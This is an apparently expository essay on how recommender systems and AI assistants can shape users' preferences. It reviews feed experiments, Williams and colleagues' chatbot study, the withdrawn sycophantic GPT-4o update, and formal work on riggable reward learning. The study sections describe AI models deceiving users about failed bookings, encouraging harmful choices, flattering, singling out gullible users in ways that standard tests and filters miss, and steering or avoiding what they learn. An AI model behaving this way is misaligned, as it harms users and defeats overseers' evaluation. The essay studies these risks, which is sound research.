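*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own feed. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues paid US users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before, so the study tested both switching the algorithm on for some people and switching it off for others.

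Switching it on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively

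The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these opinions. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and fewer posts from news organizations. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. Afterwards, 60% more of the posts on their chronological feeds would have come from conservative accounts than in the comparison group. People who later turn the algorithm off still follow these accounts and keep reading their posts.

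This may also explain earlier null results. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another experiment, which greatly reduced the content that users saw from like-minded sources and found that such content was not polarizing. Both experiments altered the feeds of people who were already used to an algorithm. If the algorithm had already changed whom they followed and what they believed, removing it for a few months would not undo those changes. An auditor who measures a system's influence by turning the system off can therefore underestimate that influence.

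Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture, such as how much they like to be in control, and may react differently to the same posts. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences. Democrats' opinions barely changed, so the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents. It also may not carry over to other platforms or years.

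Still, this is the strongest of the three field experiments for the claim that a deployed system changes people. It is also the closest to the formal models, because following an account is a choice that shapes what a person sees later. It doesn't establish that the change was profitable. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, but that feed also showed them more popular posts, which averaged about 13,000 likes, compared with 2,800 in the other feed. Better entertainment could explain the extra use even if nobody's preferences had changed. The rightward shift also doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to cultivate conservatives. The algorithm might instead have ranked popular posts higher or followed rules X's engineers wrote.

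### What an engagement objective selects

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm that examines more directly what the objective rewards. In February 2023, the audit collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One set held the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, which it chose by predicting likes, replies and other engagement. The other held the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about every tweet without knowing which set it came from.

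Compared with the latest political tweets, those the algorithm chose expressed more hostility to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Users said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the latest ones overall (0.06), but for political tweets they preferred the latest ones by 0.18. This matches the gap between Ana's clicks and her wish to be well informed, and suggests that people's considered choices can't fully explain what the algorithm showed them.

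An engagement objective can therefore favour posts that worsen readers' feelings about their opponents. This influence would be a side effect of optimising for engagement. Showing that the objective rewards the influence itself would require evidence that people who dislike their opponents more go on to click more. Milli and colleagues can't show this because they didn't follow users over time. They measured feelings immediately after each tweet, so they also can't say whether the change lasted.

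Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. The new feed contained less anger and less partisan hostility, but nearly all of the reduction came from showing fewer tweets by the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A designer who ranked Ana's feed by her stated wishes instead of her clicks might make it calmer and still reinforce the views she already holds. The experiment had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so it can't show what a platform with millions of posts could do.

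### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

A chatbot can adapt its reasons to a person's exact words, which gives it more ways to earn approval than a recommender system has when choosing among existing posts. In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues examined what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on ratings from its users rather than from paid reviewers (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Developers have reasons to do this because user ratings are free and satisfied users come back.

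The researchers started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. The same model simulated the users and rated the answers, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated them. In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated thumbs down. They then trained the model on these labels to make it more likely to produce what users had liked. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from individually labelled conversations, without comparing two answers to the same question. The new model talked to users in the next round, and this continued until ratings stopped rising.

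Williams and colleagues designed four settings in which a user might reward bad behaviour.

| Setting | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and stop mentioning its dangers |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
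| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users took the step |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly even with extreme views |

The model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at the start, apart from some of its advice on risky steps, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

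These settings differ in how much they involve changing preferences. In the therapy conversations, the model mostly flattered a wish the user already had. When it claimed to have booked a ticket, it deceived the user about the facts. The clearest case of changing what someone wants is the assistant that couldn't book a flight to New York and asked whether the user really wanted to go in this weather. A user who dropped the idea would have no failed booking to complain about. The risky-advice setting is similar, because the user was undecided and the model influenced the choice that would later determine its rating.

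The experiment shows that models can learn to exploit an objective that rewards approval, including by steering what users chose to do in two of the settings. It can't show how often real people would respond this way, because a language model simulated the users. Williams and colleagues call the risky-advice setup unrealistic. They cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who trained models on human feedback and found, in a study with real people, that the models learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right.

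The experiment also doesn't depend on the long horizons that drive the formal results, since its conversations lasted only one or two steps. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They attribute this to their weak training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for optimizing over long conversations improve.

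### Manipulating two users in a hundred

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. This is implausible for the therapy conversations, because many real people would thank a chatbot for an unwelcome truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into a susceptible minority, who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful wishes, and a majority who didn't. The background given to the model described susceptible users as gullible or very dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

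Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the most reward because each group liked the responses it got. The effect persisted when the model had to identify gullible users from clues other than an explicit description.

If such a model gave a harmful answer to every susceptible user, a reviewer who sampled conversations at random would find harm in only one of every 50. A test that didn't include the clues might find none. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on their trained models, and the scores often didn't change even when every user had rewarded harm. When only 2% of users had rewarded it, the trained model scored the same as the original.

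Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would overestimate how much the problem had shrunk. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about success and instead talked users out of booking. Users may never suspect this, whereas they would discover a false booking at the airport.

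The filtering model was good at recognizing the blatant harm in the therapy and political conversations but often missed the subtler steering in the other two settings. This check also requires conversations like those the chatbot was trained on, which usually only the developer has.

Williams and colleagues asked some models to write out their reasoning before they answered. The reasoning almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said, and it often included a willingness to deceive users for their own good. This doesn't prove intent, because a language model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

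### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Five months after that paper, a related problem affected real users of ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained in a public review that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model had done well in the usual automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and released the model.

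The episode supports the claim that approval ratings can reward flattery and that a deployed model can learn to flatter. Because the update combined several changes, nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone. There is also no public evidence that the model singled out susceptible users or gained approval by changing what people wanted, and it may only have told them what they already liked to hear.

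### Ratings and regret in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude to study what happens to the users. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used an automated tool that summarizes and groups conversations while protecting users' privacy.

Researchers looked for ways an assistant might lead people away from their own values or from reality. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her into thinking the land is scrub, which distorts her picture of reality. It could pressure her into putting economic needs first even though she cares more about the forest, which distorts her value judgment. Or it could write a public comment for her that doesn't express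 her position, which distorts her action.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they looked for users handing moral questions over to the assistant. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what mattered to the user. For actions, they looked for users delegating decisions that depend on their own values. Some users got complete romantic messages from Claude, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait before sending them, and seem to have sent them unchanged.

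Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which Sharma and colleagues treat as making distortion more likely, not as distortion itself. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. But low rates can still mean many cases. A service with a hypothetical 100 million conversations a week could have up to 100,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

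In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion.

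These results support the claim that objectives based on user approval can reward conversations that put people's values at risk. But the evidence is correlational, and people who ask an assistant to decide for them may give higher ratings whatever it answers. The results also don't show that Claude has learned to exploit anyone. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. But the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model.

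The evidence of actual harm came from what users said afterwards. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude returned to say that they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Other users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and had acted on them.

Regret is useful because it reflects the person's own later judgment, so researchers don't have to decide what her values ought to be. It still counts as evidence if she gave the conversation a thumbs up at the time. This makes regret a small, observable part of what an idealized-value target tries to capture. But it is an imperfect sign of manipulation, since a person may regret sending an honest message because it got a cold reply. Privacy limits also meant that Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they would miss regret that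 a user expressed in a later chat or only to a friend.

A user whose values have really changed may feel no regret. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may be grateful to the assistant that confirmed it. A count of regrets would also miss Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries until she could eat fast food without guilt.

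## How a model of someone's reflection can be steered

Alice may never regret the change in her eating habits, but an idealized-value target could still count it as a failure if she would reject it on reflection. To use such a target, though, a developer needs a reflection procedure, and each part of it requires a choice:

- which version of the person to start from
- which conditions to idealize, such as her knowledge or her calm
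- which facts and arguments to present, and in what order
- how to predict her responses
- when to stop
- how to combine results that conflict

A system can change the final answer through any of these choices while leaving the real person's wishes exactly as they were.

Developers could catch this more easily if they had a correct answer to compare with. Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers wrote the goal of maximizing paperclips into one place in its software. An engineer could make Clippy far better informed and then check that place to confirm that the goal hadn't changed. A person's values aren't stored separately like this. They are tangled up with her beliefs and habits of thought, and the reflection has to sort them out. Carlsmith examines a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which holds that things are valuable for a person because she would value them after reflecting.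 A developer who accepts this view can't test a procedure by checking its results against the person's true values, because those values are whatever the right procedure produces.

### Two orders of the same arguments

Suppose Ana reflects on how many of the stories that anger her she should read. Her view lies on a scale from 0 (none of them) to 10 (all of them), and she starts at 5. She will hear two reasonable arguments:

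- The attention argument is that publishers pick these stories because anger keeps people reading, so she should avoid most of them. It supports a 2.
- The justice argument is that anger at real wrongs is fitting and moves people to act, so she should read most of them. It supports an 8.

Ana adopts an argument's conclusion if it is within 4 points of her current view. If it is further away, she assumes the argument contains a mistake and keeps her view.

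If Ana hears the attention argument first, she moves from 5 to 2. The justice argument is then 6 points away, so she rejects it and stays at 2. If she hears the justice argument first, she moves to 8 and rejects the attention argument. Both views are stable, because hearing the two arguments again, in any order and any number of times, wouldn't move her. She has heard the same arguments in both cases, but in each she would think she had made a mistake in the other.

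The numbers are invented, and real people rarely change their minds so neatly. If Ana averaged her starting view with the conclusions of both arguments, she would end at 5 in either order. Order matters here because accepting one argument changes how she judges the next. People often judge new arguments by what they already believe, and this can be sensible, because a conclusion that clashes with much of what they believe is more likely to be wrong. Carlsmith points out that real values often form this way, as when someone moves to another state with a new partner and starts reading her books and spending time with her friends. He suspects that the order could still matter even if a person eventually learned everything.

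An assistant that earns more when Ana reads angry stories therefore only has to present the justice argument first. It doesn't need to tell her anything false or leave anything out.

### Which Ana to start from

After a year of angry headlines, Ana might start at 7 instead of 5. The attention argument is then 5 points away, so she rejects it and ends at 8 in whichever order she hears the arguments. A procedure that starts from her present self can carry the headlines' influence into her idealized values. Starting from a record of her earlier self would avoid this but would also discard anything she learned during the year.

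Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this difficulty the anchoring problem. It concerns personalized AI advisors, which help people live by their own values. The advisor might "chase the horizon" by updating to whatever the user now believes and hopes to become, or "drop anchor" by holding to the values she started with.

In Lang's design, the advisor keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap. A lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The advisor reminds her of her vegetarian ideals, and she replies that they aren't hers. There are three possible explanations:

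- The advisor's models were wrong about her.
- Her values have really changed.
- She still holds the old values but denies it, out of weakness of will or poor self-knowledge.

Saying she never held these values suggests the first explanation, and saying she no longer holds them suggests the second, but someone making excuses could say either. If an advisor always accepts her word, it will indulge her lapses, but if it never does, it will stop her from growing.

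Lang proposes that the advisor and the user reason together. The advisor asks the user what changed and explains any doubts it has. It should favour the values the user has endorsed after deliberation, but be open to revising them, because people sometimes act well against their considered judgment. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. A change that is sudden, large and poorly explained needs more justification than a small one with an obvious motive. If the conversation settles nothing, the advisor leaves its models unchanged and waits for more evidence.

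This seems sensible for handling excuses but less helpful against gradual influence. A year of headlines can change Ana's taste a little at a time, with no single change large enough to prompt hard questions. The questions can also steer her. An advisor could cross-examine her if she decides to give up angry stories but say nothing if she decides to read more of them. Lang discusses a related danger, that a user may trust the advisor's description of her more than her own and then come to match it. If Ana's assistant tells her that she has always been a fighter, she may start choosing stories as a fighter would. Lang thinks advisors should influence users cautiously by default, for example by keeping to text and neutrally worded factual claims, but regards the danger as familiar, since friends and advertisers also pose it.

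Letting Ana set the rules for accepting changes doesn't solve the problem either. Lang notes that if an advisor used its current rules to approve new ones, it would give up the authority that the approval depended on.

### Predicting her responses and deciding when to stop

Ana can't spend years hearing arguments, so the assistant may have to simulate her, and small errors in the simulation can greatly change the result. If the assistant wrongly assumes that she will accept conclusions up to 6 points away, it will predict that hearing the attention argument and then the justice argument would move her to 8, when she would actually stay at 2.

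An AI could check its predictions of a person's reflection by asking her, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that the questions can do damage. A person can give sensible answers only about situations she understands. A powerful AI would have to break a strange choice into smaller questions that she can handle safely, and then work out what her answers imply. If it did this badly, it could corrupt her judgment or draw the wrong conclusion from her answers.

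Dai has also suggested relying on a very detailed simulation of a person, who could live in familiar and supportive surroundings, out of reach of anyone who wanted to manipulate her. This would protect her reflection from some kinds of steering, but she might work out that she is in a simulation and behave differently. She might also put her own interests ahead of those of the real person she stands in for.

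When reflection ends can be just as important. Suppose Ana also hears a compromise argument, which supports a 5, that she should read about half of these stories and save them for a weekly digest. If she hears the attention, compromise and justice arguments in that order, she moves to 2, then to 5, then to 8. She has no stable view while she can keep hearing all three, because some argument can always move her again. Whoever decides when she stops reflecting therefore also determines her conclusion.

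Carlsmith finds no natural stopping point for idealized reflection. Someone could define their values as what ten copies of them would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking each step. They would then ask why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or more copies to check the checkers. A developer with a limited budget has to stop somewhere, and would find it hard to show that the chosen point was better than one that gave a different answer.

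### Who chooses the conditions

Full information isn't a neutral condition, because no human mind could hold it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce patterns of light between tiny mirrors. This "galaxy Joe" can't explain the appeal to him, but insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this version of him has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. Even complete knowledge might not settle conflicts between values, because no fact determines how Ana should weigh her peace of mind against her solidarity with victims of injustice.

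If Ana chose the conditions herself, she may be torn about those too, and her choice could depend on what she happened to read that week. Treating her choice as final would also put it beyond criticism, even though some people might happily pick a procedure that locked in their beliefs before they learned anything new.

Objecting that people wouldn't pick a procedure if they were better informed is circular, because it relies on an idealized person to decide what counts as idealizing someone. A developer could require only that the person who comes out of the procedure approves of it, but that is far too easy to satisfy. If someone brainwashed Ana into caring only about paperclips, she would be grateful for the brainwashing because it had taught her to care about them.

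Carlsmith thinks it's possible that most sensible procedures lead to similar values, in which case the details may not matter much. He adds that even procedures that disagree may share some conclusions, since hardly any plausible idealized version of a person would want to spend her resources on eating bricks.

Such partial agreement would limit steering but not prevent it. Suppose every reasonable procedure leads to the conclusion that Ana should avoid false stories, but the procedures give different results for true stories that make her angry. A reviewer could see that something had gone wrong if the assistant modeled Ana as endorsing false stories on reflection, but would have no grounds for complaint if it modeled her as endorsing the true ones, even if the assistant had picked its procedure because it led to more clicks.

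Carlsmith ends up treating his possible idealized selves as advisers he is free to follow or ignore. He thinks a person partly creates her values by choosing, so no hypothetical version of her can do all the choosing in advance. This approach works for someone reflecting for herself, but an AI that optimizes for a person's idealized values needs a definite target, so its developer can't leave open which idealized self to follow in the same way.

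### Combining results that conflict

One way to deal with path dependence is to simulate the reflection many times, with the arguments in different orders, and combine the results. Suppose a developer does this 100 times and each simulated Ana ranks three options:

| Runs | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Give up the news | Weekly digest | Keep reading angry stories |
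| 35 | Keep reading angry stories | Weekly digest | Give up the news |
| 20 | Weekly digest | Keep reading angry stories | Give up the news |
| 5 | Weekly digest | Give up the news | Keep reading angry stories |

If the option with the most first choices wins, Ana should give up the news. If the top two go to a runoff, she should keep reading angry stories, which beat giving up the news by 55 to 45. But the weekly digest would beat either one head to head, by 60 to 40 against giving up the news and by 65 to 35 against the angry stories. A developer who had seen the table could therefore get any of the three results by choosing among familiar voting rules.

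The problem grows when many people's reflections must be combined. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose aligning governments, companies and AI systems with the will of humanity, which they define as everyone's considered preferences about all possible futures. They acknowledge that reaching a single decision requires a rule for combining these preferences, called an aggregation function, and they leave open which rule is right. A vote on the rule wouldn't settle the question, because combining the votes would also require a rule.

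### Arguments that persuade without being right

Ana's arguments were all reasonable, but a system that searches for persuasive arguments may also find unreasonable ones. Dai compares human values to image classifiers, which can label ordinary photographs correctly but fail on photographs altered slightly to fool them (adversarial examples). Dai argues that people probably have similar weak spots, because they formed their values in a narrow range of situations and may respond almost at random outside it.

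An AI trying to learn what people most want will look for whatever they approve of most strongly. Dai argues that this is also a good way to find adversarial examples. Suppose an assistant could show Ana 10,000 arguments, and ten of them exploit a quirk in her reasoning that makes them more convincing to her than any sound argument. An argument picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of those ten, but the one she would find most convincing is certain to be. This can result from the AI's sincere attempt to help, without anyone intending it. A developer who trained an AI to do philosophy by having philosophers grade its arguments would run the same risk.

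One objection is that if a person's own values are the standard, it is unclear how an argument that changes them could be wrong. Dai replies that it seems mistaken to treat someone's near-random reactions to strange situations as her real values. This is plausible for extreme cases, but other cases are harder to judge. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may call it brainwashing, while someone who has may call it the truest book she knows. A reflection procedure has to either include the book or leave it out, and either choice favours one of them.

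One possible test is whether the same method could have persuaded her of anything. If a pattern of flashing pixels could instil any belief, the fact that it instilled a certain belief is no evidence for that belief. But people's love for their home town would also fail this test, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. Some manipulative messages would pass it, because they work for only one conclusion. Dai's argument is therefore strongest when a persuasive argument rests on a false claim or an invalid step, which outsiders can find, and weaker when only values are in dispute.

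Another researcher replied to Dai that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when something is beyond their understanding. Explicit reasoning has also worked in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai agrees that people might reach correct conclusions given enough time and friendly discussion, but thinks perhaps only a few would.

Gut feeling also gives some protection. If a grand theory implies that a whole class of people must die, revulsion is a good reason to doubt the theory. But intuition and reasoning can fail together, especially when someone wants to believe the conclusion. Dai cites cults and conspiracy theories as cases where humans have already overcome both defenses in other people, and expects a more powerful search for persuasive arguments to succeed more often. Dai's case rests largely on analogy, so experiments are needed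 to show how often people would fall for such arguments. Some experiments now measure how an AI's help changes people's conclusions.

### Steering on purpose and by accident

Dai also expects people to use AI to shift other people's values in their own favour. Attackers have an advantage because they can easily measure whether a target has accepted a view and keep trying until she does. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Ana could protect herself by cutting off all outside contact, but then she would also stop learning from other people.

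A model of Ana's reflection can become skewed without any such plan. Suppose the records of her behaviour fit three accounts of her idealized values equally well. In the first she wants calm weekly summaries, in the second long investigations, and in the third plenty of stories that anger her. The assistant can satisfy these wishes with scores of 60, 40 and 90 out of 100, respectively. If the developer rewards it for satisfying the idealized Ana and also lets it decide which account is right, it will score highest by choosing the third. A developer who tried several reflection procedures and kept the one with the highest satisfaction score would introduce the same bias. To avoid this bias, the assistant would have to treat all three accounts as equally likely, regardless of how well it could satisfy each one.

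Ordinary modelling errors, such as misjudging how open-minded Ana is, can push the result in any direction. Selection by satisfaction consistently pushes it towards whatever is easiest to provide. On Carroll and colleagues' account of intent, steering is deliberate only if the system plans around its effect on the result, for example by putting the justice argument first because it predicts that Ana will then end at 8.

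A developer could look for these differences by making long investigations the easiest thing to provide, retraining the assistant and running the reflection again. If Ana's supposed values stayed the same, an ordinary error would be the likelier explanation. If she now appeared to want long investigations, the reward had influenced the answer. This test wouldn't distinguish deliberate steering from accidental selection, because both would follow the reward. That would require evidence of how the system made its choices. The distinction may matter less for preventing the harm, and researchers have formally studied when a value learner can gain by influencing what it is taught, whether or not it plans to.

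### Small steps, each approved by the last

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that asking what an idealized version of oneself would approve of is a useful guide to what is good but a poor definition of it. He suggests that people improve in small steps, first fixing the most obvious problems with their situation, such as the threat of a catastrophe or the lack of time to think. The slightly wiser people they became would then choose the next improvement, and so on, so nobody would have to trust anyone as alien as galaxy Joe.

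In one version, an AI protects people while they deliberate, and they judge the future a year at a time. People in 2028 decide whether 2029 looks good, and if it does, people in 2029 decide about 2030. Christiano finds this a bit scary, but no worse than how people already use their own judgment to plan the coming year. He also imagines them deciding in advance which influences they want to be open to, instead of trying to spot manipulation in every action. Dai worries about this because people's views develop through contact with others who are competing with them, some of whom may have AI advisers of their own.

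It matters that the approval comes before the change. Suppose an advertisement would make someone happily obsessed with paperclips. She would be delighted with the result afterwards, but if she sees beforehand what it would do to her, she can refuse to watch it. This protection weakens when the future is hard to understand. If she can't make sense of next year's world and asks only whether the people in it seem happy, she is relying on the judgment of people the advertisement has already changed, and she would approve the advertisement.

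Approving each step doesn't limit the total change. Suppose Ana, at 5 on the scale, approves any change of up to one point a year, and so does each later Ana. An assistant that moves her one point a year will bring her to 9 in four years with her approval each time, even if the original Ana would have been appalled by a 9. Giving the original Ana a veto over anything more than 2 points from her own view would stop the drift at 7, but it would also stop her from reaching a 9 for good reasons, which brings back the anchoring problem.

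The case is harder for the method when someone has influenced Ana before she approves anything. If a year of headlines has moved her to 7, she may approve a fair discussion of both arguments, reject the attention argument and end at 8. Every approval is sincere, and nobody manipulates her after the process begins, but the earlier influence still determines the result.

Her approval may still have some value, though. The headlines may have given her a taste for outrage without changing how much she dislikes being used. If she learns how the assistant chose last year's stories, she may refuse to let it run the next step. This can work only if the influence hasn't changed the values she would use to judge it, and she hears about it from a source the assistant doesn't control. If the influence changed her trust in the assistant instead, she may dismiss the warning. Rerunning the process from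 a record made before she had the assistant could show that the starting point mattered, but not which result was better.

Christiano expects the method of taking small steps to lose much of its value once people have fixed the obvious problems, because they then face hard questions about which kind of idealization is best. Even the early steps involve value judgments. When a person wants conflicting things, the choice of step can favour some of those wants over others. In a group, it can shift power from some members to others, who then have more say over the next step.

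## When a system can influence the values it is supposed to learn

An assistant that chooses which argument Ana hears first may also be choosing what it will later be rewarded for. Any system that can influence someone's values while it is still learning them has the same opportunity. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when such a system can gain by steering what it learns.

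Their running example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, who always gives a definite answer, and treats that answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is banker and 1 if it is doctor. The child represents an AI, and the parents the people who teach it what to value.

### Three beliefs about the parents

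Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what it believes the parents will say.

| What the child believes | If it asks the mother | If it asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say banker or doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% banker, 50% doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
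| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if its expected result depends on what the learner does. For example, a child might ask one parent which career to pursue, already knowing that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The child is then choosing a career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

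A process is unriggable if the learner's actions make no difference to the result on average:

Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h] is the same for every policy π

Here h is a complete history of the learner's actions and observations, and P(h | π) is the probability that policy π produces it. E[R | h] is the average of the reward functions the process might settle on after that history. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, asking either parent gives an even mix of the banker and doctor reward functions. The condition must also hold from every point partway through the process.

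An uninfluenceable process meets a stronger condition. The right answer depends only on facts that the learner can't change, so its actions can reveal the answer but not affect it:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over every possible world μ

P(R | μ) is the probability that R is the right reward function in world μ, and it stays the same whatever the learner does. The history h affects only P(μ | h), the learner's belief about which world it is in. If the parents always agree, the child can ask either one to find out whether it lives in a banker world or a doctor world.

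Parents who answer independently don't meet this condition. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, while one who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. The child could be in this world after hearing either answer, so both would have to be right in it, which is impossible. The answer therefore depends on which parent the child chooses to ask, and not on any fact about the world.

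The child follows the same rule in all three cases, so whether the process is riggable doesn't depend on the rule alone. It also depends on how well the learner can predict its teachers. If a child who started with no idea of the answers could find out what each parent would say before asking, the process would be riggable.

### Paying for the convenient answer

Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses one point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that earns 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father earns only 1. But asking her is worse under either reward function, so the child accepts a guaranteed loss to choose which one applies. The banker reward function gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, and the doctor reward function gives 0 and 1.

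Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a loss of this kind. They also prove that, for any riggable process, changing only the reward functions can make the best policy accept such a loss. A riggable process that causes no trouble with one set of reward functions may therefore cause serious trouble with another.

They then used Q-learning to train agents in a grid of twelve squares. Each agent started between some money and a stethoscope, both one move away. The father was also one square away, and the mother was two. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. Reaching the money gave a reward of 10 if banking was the right career, and reaching the stethoscope gave a reward of 1 if medicine was. Until an agent had asked a parent, it gave each career a 50% chance of being right.

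When the mother was certain to say banker, the agent learned to walk to her, hear the answer and come back for the money, for a reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under the banker reward function. But the learning rule counted only answers the agent had heard, so the money would have been worth half as much without the detour.

When both parents would say doctor, the agent avoided asking them. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.7. The agent instead went straight for the money, which earned a nominal 4.9 (half of 10, minus a 0.1 penalty for one move). Since medicine was the right career, the agent's true reward was −0.1.

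Ana's assistant could be in this position if it treats her as undecided between calm summaries and angry stories until she says which she wants. If it expects her to choose the summaries, and they earn it less reward than the stories, it does better by never asking. An investigator who searched its logs for a distorted answer would find none, because the assistant would have gained by not asking Ana what she wanted.

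### How an unriggable process can still go wrong

An unriggable process removes the incentive to push the average result in one direction, but it allows other kinds of manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game. The agent earns a point for a white win if it plays white, or for a black win if it plays black. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

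The agent has a 50% chance of getting each reward function whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, an agent playing white earns its point when black wins. Losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the best policy is to swap and then play to lose. The average doesn't reveal this because it ignores which reward function goes with which side.

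A milder problem appeared in the grid when all four combinations of answers were equally likely. The agent had no way to favour banking over medicine, but it could still choose which parent to ask based on convenience. It asked the father because he was closer, which gave it an expected reward of 5.2, compared with 5.0 for asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues had stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. By that standard the agent earned only 2.45 on average, because the father disagreed with her half the time.

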